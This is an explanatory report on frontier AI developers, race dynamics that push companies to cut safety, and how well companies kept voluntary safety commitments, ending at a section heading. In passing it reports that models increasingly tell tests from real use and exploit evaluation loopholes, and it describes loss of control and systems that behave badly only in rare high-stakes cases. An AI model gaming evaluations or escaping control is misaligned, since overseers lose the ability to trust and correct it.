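# Who Should Build Advanced AI, and Can Commercial Developers Afford to Put Safety First?

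## What does the question ask, and who builds frontier AI today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. The organisations that train them, called frontier developers, are a handful of companies, mostly American and some Chinese, that compete for customers, staff and capital. Some also warn that their own products could do enormous harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted 93 pages of its stock-market filing to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried.

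People tend to treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether companies, nonprofits, universities or governments should build frontier AI. The second is whether a company that puts safety first can keep doing so while its rivals do not. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone who thinks governments should build frontier AI still needs to know whether a careful company can survive, because companies are building it now. And a careful company's survival would not prove that companies are the right builders. A private firm might run a powerful technology safely and still have no right to decide for everybody how to use it.

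People who doubt that careful companies can survive expect a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. Anthropic calls the opposite a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it.

### What "ethical" and "safe" cover

Discussions of ethical AI companies can cover copyright, bias, energy use, job losses and military sales. A narrower sense of "ethical" matters most when choosing who should build advanced AI. In that sense, an ethical developer does not impose serious harm on other people for its own gain, and a safe system is unlikely to cause such harm or help anyone else cause it.

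The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes harm caused by malicious use from harm caused by malfunctions. In malicious use, a person uses the system to commit fraud, break into computers or make a weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. More ordinary malfunctions hurt users, as when a system invents facts or gives bad medical advice. AI can also harm people who have never used it, as when someone makes fake intimate images of them.

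Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction, which gives the buyer and seller little reason to consider it. This is why severe harm to outsiders is the hard case. A company has a commercial reason to fix bad advice because customers who receive it can cancel their subscriptions, but a person infected with an engineered disease has no such leverage. Compensation afterwards would not help much either, because no company has the assets to pay for a pandemic.

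### A test for safety-first development

Safety-first development means giving up money, time or market position when safety requires it, even when rivals do not. Every frontier developer says it cares about safety, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether a company gave up something for safety that its rivals kept.

A developer passes the test if it holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing while a competitor sells an equivalent one. Adding a filter that business customers have asked for does not pass. Even an excellent filter of this kind pays for itself, so it is no evidence of how the company behaves when safety and revenue conflict. Obeying a law that binds every developer equally also fails, as does making a promise, at least until keeping it becomes expensive.

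The test has weak points. Outsiders seldom see how much a developer gives up, and a company that is short of chips can describe a delay as caution. A developer can also pass the test without sacrificing enough. It might, for example, give up a month of revenue when the hazard was serious enough to justify giving up a year's.

### The builders

Almost every builder at or near the frontier, whatever its legal form, depends on sales and on investors who expect a return. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of its board. It has also had public shareholders since it listed on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) cites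 the company's filing, which reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. The company still makes no profit and needs investors. The share sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and a private placement with Nvidia, Google and others raised a further $26 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*).

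OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also been a PBC since October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, said that most of its revenue now comes from sales to businesses. OpenAI is still private, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at the start of December.

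In China, private and state money are hard to separate. DeepSeek is a private company, and Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control when he took in outside capital. But its investors include the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, along with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to registry records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions also took part in a round of nearly $16 billion.

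| Type of builder | Examples | Legal form | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Alphabet (Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (Grok) | Ordinary for-profit companies | Older businesses such as advertising and cloud computing; sales of securities |
| | Anthropic | PBC with a Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sales of AI services; share sales |
| Private companies | Mistral AI (France) | Ordinary for-profit company | Private investors; sales |
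| Companies under a nonprofit | OpenAI | Private PBC under a nonprofit foundation | Sales, mostly to businesses; private investors |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek | Private company under its founder's control | Private and state-backed investors |
| | Alibaba, Tencent | Ordinary listed companies | Online shopping, games, cloud computing |
| Nonprofit and university projects | Allen Institute for AI (OLMo models); two Swiss federal universities and a national computing centre (Apertus) | Charity; public universities | Donations and grants; public research funds |
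| State-funded models | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi (Falcon models) | Government research institute | Government budget |

OLMo, Apertus and Falcon are useful systems that researchers can study more freely than commercial ones, but none of them ranks among the most capable.

### Why companies dominate

The main reason is cost. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and specialised staff. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If that growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

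Even that is small beside what the industry spends on buildings and machines. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion in 2026. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, their plans rose from more than $640 billion in January to $720 to $745 billion by July. In October the top of the range fell by $5 billion because Microsoft trimmed its figure after late deliveries, while Meta raised the bottom of its own range. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135 to $145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. SpaceX plans to spend another $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion next year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed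 in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

These sums cover much more than building a model. A half-billion-dollar training run would take less than a thousandth of what the four companies plan to spend. Most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), but that includes answering customers' requests, running the companies' own search and advertising, and renting capacity to other developers. Anthropic rents such capacity, and the Hindustan Times article puts its commitments for computing power and data centres at about $900 billion. The spending measures the scale of resources a frontier developer can draw on, whether it owns the machines or rents them.

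Large profits from older businesses no longer cover this spending. Five companies (the same four and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its share from operating cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Companies have turned to the capital markets to fill the gap. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua.

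A university or a charity cannot raise as much money as commercial developers can. Investors put up tens of billions because they hope to profit, and donors rarely have that much to give. A government could raise such sums through taxes or borrowing.

Besides money, leading developers have the advantage of internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Their staff can study the newest behaviour before anyone else and use these systems to help build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Associated Press reported that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If that advantage keeps growing, an outsider with only money will find it harder to catch up.

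### Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

A safety framework is a company's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments: if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take a certain step before it continues. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, with evidence up to December 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" until safeguards met a set standard. Meta promised to stop development at its "critical" level and not to release a model at its "high" level. Microsoft promised further review and mitigation at both levels, which leaves it more discretion. The weakness of these frameworks is that the company that writes the thresholds also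 judges whether a model has crossed them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that judgement before release. The frameworks also typically lack numerical limits on risk like those used in nuclear power and aviation.

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies released their own pledges that December. Individual companies make commitments too. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping them entirely, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has also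 championed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Some safety measures are no longer voluntary, since California and the European Union now require certain developers to disclose how they manage risk. A company that breaks a promise not covered by law may lose reputation and staff, but it faces no penalty for the breach itself.

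### How to compare builders

Incentives come first because they shape how a builder uses everything else it has. They depend on what the builder gains by hurrying and what it loses by waiting. A company gains revenue and market share by hurrying. A government may want a military lead, and a university team may want to publish before another team does. Every type of builder has reasons to rush, but the reasons differ in strength and in how much an outsider can change them.

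Good motives do little without competence, which here means the skill to make a system work and to notice if it is dangerous. Danger has become harder to notice because, as Bengio and colleagues warned, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A builder with weak testers could therefore release a dangerous system in good faith.

The terms of a developer's funding matter as much as the amount. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power has to keep its revenue growing, which makes every month of delay more expensive. Investors can also change their minds. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both figures after interest fell short. A developer funded by a donor or a government ministry avoids pressure from shareholders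 but depends on that funder instead.

Accountability is the power of people outside an organisation to find out what it has done and to make it stop, change or pay. Shareholders, courts, regulators and voters each have some of that power over some builders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a legal duty to the public, but it constrains them only to the extent that somebody can enforce it. There is little evidence of how well this works in practice, because few PBCs have public shareholders and those few are far smaller than Anthropic.

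Concentrated power is a technical risk because services in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so one fault can spread through all of them. It is also a political risk. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Liang controls DeepSeek, and a government that owned the only frontier system would hold more power than either man. Dividing the work among many builders would spread that power, but it would also add competitors to the race.

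## Why might competing companies spend too little on safety?

An AI company could spend too little on safety even if it had no competitors, because the worst harms would fall on people outside the company.

### One company with no rivals

Suppose a company's new system carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, and another $1 billion of testing and safeguards would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people outside the company. Unless those people can make the company pay for the harm, the company would spend $1 billion and save nothing.

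Liability law exists to close that gap. A court can order the company to pay for the harm, but it cannot collect more than the company has. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $250 million, and it still has no financial reason to spend the billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a disaster ten times worse costs the owners nothing extra. Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company expecting a government rescue has even less to fear. Trout works for an AI insurance underwriter, but the judgment-proof argument predates the AI insurance business by decades.

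A larger company has more reason to spend on safety, but it can still spend too little. The owners of a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, would save an expected $10 billion by halving the risk, so they would pay $1 billion to do it. They would still refuse to pay $20 billion for a precaution worth $50 billion to the world.

Reducing AI risk is worth very large sums to society, but no company captures enough of the benefit to spend on that scale by itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The result depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk,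 which nobody knows well.

Self-interest perhaps works best against the very worst risks, because a disaster that killed most people would kill a company's directors and employees too. Yet safety still collapses in the best-known model of an AI race, which assumes from the start that a disaster would harm the developers as well.

### What one rival changes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

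A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It compares two options:

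- Let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the rival, so the expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- Overtake. The rival succeeds with a probability just below s − Δ, and its own success is worth 1, so the expected payoff is about s − Δ.

The rival is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader is any safer than that, the rival gains by cutting corners and overtaking. The leader therefore chooses

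s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.3 raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Complete safety requires a lead of at least 0.5.

If the leader with the 0.1 lead tries to be more careful and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would give the rival a payoff of nearly 0.4, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.25. So the rival overtakes, and the winning system is less safe than the one the leader wanted to build. The leader knows this and cuts its own safety first, even though neither team wants a disaster or underestimates the danger.

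Because Δ and s are in the same units, Δ measures the lead as a fraction of the progress a developer would give up for complete safety. If full precautions would delay a system by ten months, a three-month lead is roughly a Δ of 0.3 and a one-month lead is roughly 0.1. A lead that looks comfortable to investors may therefore be small compared with the delay that safety requires. If systems become harder to make safe as they become more capable, a lead of the same number of months allows for a smaller share of the necessary precautions.

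Enmity matters as much as the lead, and a developer can have it without hating its rivals. A developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power may have high enmity because it could go bankrupt if a rival wins. So may a developer that thinks nobody else can be trusted with powerful AI. This is a problem for companies founded on safety, since they often exist because of distrust of rivals. OpenAI in effect promised to keep its enmity low in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to success before it did.

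### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for any number of teams and for three states of knowledge. The table shows the chances of disaster from these formulas when e = 0.5. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting.

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
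|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column, five teams are more dangerous than two. This can change at still higher values of µ when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams do not know how capable they or their rivals are. A small cut in safety then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, whereas it decides the race between two teams that know they are nearly level.

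The result about information depends on two strong assumptions, that the tiniest advantage wins for certain and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed both in a two-player model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because players who learn that they are far apart race less hard. Those who learn that they are close still cut corners, but this effect dominates only in very decisive races, where a small advantage almost guarantees a win. Luck plays a large part in real AI development, so the case for secrecy looks weak. The more overall safety also depends on the loser's system, the more dangerous the race becomes, because the player who is behind cuts more corners and both players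 are tempted to rely on each other's precautions.

The effect of adding rivals is also less settled than the 2013 model suggests. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals are the worst case. In his model, each company decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions any company chooses. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the pressure to loosen is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of companies. This is 0 for one company, 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The pressure is weaker in a crowded field because one company's small loosening is unlikely to change who wins.

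In Polborn's full formula, three rivals create more pressure to cut safety than two do once a company values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. A founder who expects the winner to gain most of the world economy might well meet that condition.

Polborn also found that the most reckless company sets the level of risk for everybody. Once one company has loosened its restrictions, the others' caution no longer reduces the risk and only lowers their chance of winning. This result follows from assuming that the risk depends only on the most dangerous system. If every careless system adds some risk of its own, as seems likelier for misuse, one company's caution still reduces the total.

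A later paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses a similar puzzle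 about states. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

Competitive pressure is one explanation for why executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology, and why they ask governments for rules that would bind their own companies. But an insincere company could behave the same way as a sincere one stuck in a race, so outsiders can infer little about motive from this behaviour.

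In the 2026 model, if a company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals' best response is to slow down too. In the 2013 model, extra caution by a company with a narrow lead invites its rival to overtake. The effect of caution in the real race therefore depends largely on whether a small lead decides everything.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Two simple games illustrate this difference. In both, companies A and B each choose to be careful or to hurry. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

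In a prisoner's dilemma, hurrying is better whatever the other company does:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to hurry or be careful. If B is careful, A's payoff is 4 for hurrying and 3 for being careful. If B hurries, A's payoff is 1 for hurrying and 0 for being careful. Trust does not help, because A does better by hurrying even if it is certain that B will be careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

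An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, needs only a small change. The 3 and the 4 swap places:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each company's best outcome is for both to be careful, but its worst is still to be careful alone. With these numbers, a company should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be too. Two companies that both prefer safety may still hurry because neither is sure the other will be careful.

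Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine, before they will cooperate. In an assurance game, good evidence that the other side intends to cooperate may be enough. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. The table applies these factors to the assurance game above, changing one number at a time.

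| Factor | What it means for a company | Change in the example | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | It thinks its rival is likely to be careful | None; its confidence rises instead | 50% |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Hurrying past a careful rival gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 33% |
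| Shared downside | A race in which both hurry is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

The factors affect one another. If fines reduce the gain from hurrying, each company also has more reason to expect the other to be careful. Both trust and distrust can build on themselves, so Askell and colleagues saw openness about safety work as useful. This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, because a company can show how carefully it is working without showing how close it is to the next breakthrough. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a detailed safety report reveals a good deal about what a system can do.

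Repeated competition also encourages safety, because a company that will face the same rivals next year can reward them for taking care and punish them for cheating. This makes a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. Frontier developers release new systems often, so they have had many chances to learn how their rivals behave. The advantage disappears if one developer expects to pull so far ahead that the competition will end. Recursive self-improvement could create that expectation, whether or not it is correct.

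Askell and colleagues left open which game the companies are playing, and the answer probably differs between risks. When every developer believes a danger would destroy its own business, each has little reason to rush ahead alone, so the assurance game fits. The prisoner's dilemma fits better when the harm falls on outsiders or when one developer doesn't believe the warnings.

### What people do in a laboratory race

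In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people, rather than the calculating players assumed in theory, behave in a technology race. They paired volunteers online and had each one play a company. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

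Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that could wipe out a player's earnings. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a 60% maximum chose Unsafe about as often as those facing a 90% maximum. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

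Unsafe choices were common even at 90%, probably because players could gain by taking a small risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win by choosing Unsafe just once, with a setback risk of only 10% and an expected payoff of about 99 units. A real company might be tempted to cut corners in the same way.

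After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. If a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's previous choice, and seems to have disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

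The experiment supports the idea behind the assurance game, that many people's willingness to be careful depends on what the other side has just done. It cannot show that competition causes carelessness, because no group played without a rival for comparison. It also leaves out the externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. And volunteers playing for a few minutes differ greatly from a board of directors with lawyers and debts.

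Expert opinion is the other evidence on how much the race matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The average of their informed guesses was a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar. Consistent with the externality problem, the experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but placed most responsibility on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

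### When safety pays for itself

Spending on safety often benefits the company that does it. Businesses buy AI systems to do work, and a system that invents figures or deletes the wrong files is a bad product. Customers who can recognise safer products will pay more for them and avoid companies with a poor record. A company that hopes to sell to the same customers in ten years has reason to protect its reputation.

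Other people can also press companies to be careful. Skilled researchers can choose their employer, and Askell and colleagues noted that technology workers had already shown how much they cared about the social effects of their products. People who have been hurt can sue. Insurers can charge careless clients more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them, although Trout records cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business or settled for superficial checks. A careless company may also provoke regulation that costs it more than the precautions would have.

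The benefit of being first may also be exaggerated. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Drug companies also race to market, yet they do not generally abandon safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. If so, the same familiar, well-tested pressures can prevent a race to the bottom in AI, but AI companies have faced less of them so far.

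The race model shows how much customer demand for safety could matter. In the original version, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If customers value safety enough to make up for half of that loss, the rival must cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead. When Δ is 0.1 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety level can be 0.4 instead of 0.2. If customers made up for the whole loss, developers would have no reason to cut safety. Anthropic's race-to-the-top strategy depends partly on customers and rivals responding in this way.

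Market pressure works well only when a harm is visible, falls mostly on the buyer, and can be traced to the company responsible. A coding assistant that wrecks a customer's database meets all three conditions. The customer notices within hours, knows whose product did it, and can cancel the contract or sue. For failures like this, competition probably makes AI safer, because unhappy customers can switch to a rival.

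Customers are less likely to push developers to prevent fraud, because the victim of an AI-written scam is usually not a customer of the company whose model wrote it and may never learn which model that was. Bengio and colleagues found that such misuse is well documented but that systematic data on its extent is scarce, so even buyers who care about it could not easily tell which developer's models criminals prefer. Similarly, after an outbreak of an engineered disease, investigators might never establish that a chatbot had helped create it.

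Companies have only a partial commercial incentive to prevent loss of control. Customers dislike systems that ignore instructions, so some of the work that makes a system obedient pays for itself. But a system that behaves well in ordinary use and badly only in rare, high-stakes situations would satisfy its customers until it failed, and the company might not know about the flaw either. Obedience also doesn't prevent misuse, because a system that follows instructions perfectly is more useful to criminals too.

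Trout's survey of the economics makes a similar distinction between accidents that hurt a company's own customers and catastrophes that hurt everyone else. A developer can therefore have an excellent safety record with its customers while neglecting the precautions that matter most to outsiders, and this neglect would not show up in its sales figures.

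## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept many of the promises that were easy to keep and weakened several of the more demanding ones. Some missed deadlines or interpreted a promise so narrowly that it no longer applied. Others changed a promise before it could become difficult to keep. These changes are the hardest to judge, because a company that publicly revises a voluntary policy breaks no rule.

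### The promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those disagreements.

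The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had only had five months to act.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero here and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists work out at 17%.)

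All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal or leak a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. So companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell their products, as the economics of externalities would predict.

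These scores measure disclosure, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than what it discloses. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. A company may protect its weights well but have good reason to keep the details private, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some points were also easy to earn. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made content, but many got full marks because they made no audio or images. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, even though Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

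One of the five indicators OpenAI missed was giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. During the study period, OpenAI also dissolved its best-known safety research team, which its score of 83% does not show.

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly capable systems.

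| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
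| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The index mostly grades what companies do, whether or not they promised to do it. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators and graded only areas they knew. The experts relied on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Some indicators reflect the institute's own views. For example, a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

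Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it cannot supervise their use as OpenAI supervises ChatGPT. But this does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised.

The index's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies were backing away from their promise to release new systems only with sufficient safeguards (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*).

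### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to do two things, one much harder than the other. According to a summary the law firm Freshfields wrote soon afterwards, each company would publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable. It would also not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

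Many companies were late even with the first part. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. Four more companies have signed since the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have published related documents that METR counts separately.

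The latest check is in the July 2026 index, which covers nine companies. Seven had signed the commitments at Seoul, and five of those had published frameworks. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not done so more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, but it based Anthropic's entry on the company's own survey answer.

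The second part, the promise to stop, is much harder to check. Each company judges its own models and can revise its framework at any time, so it can follow the wording of the Seoul text while making it less and less likely that it will ever have to stop.

### OpenAI's 20% for safety research

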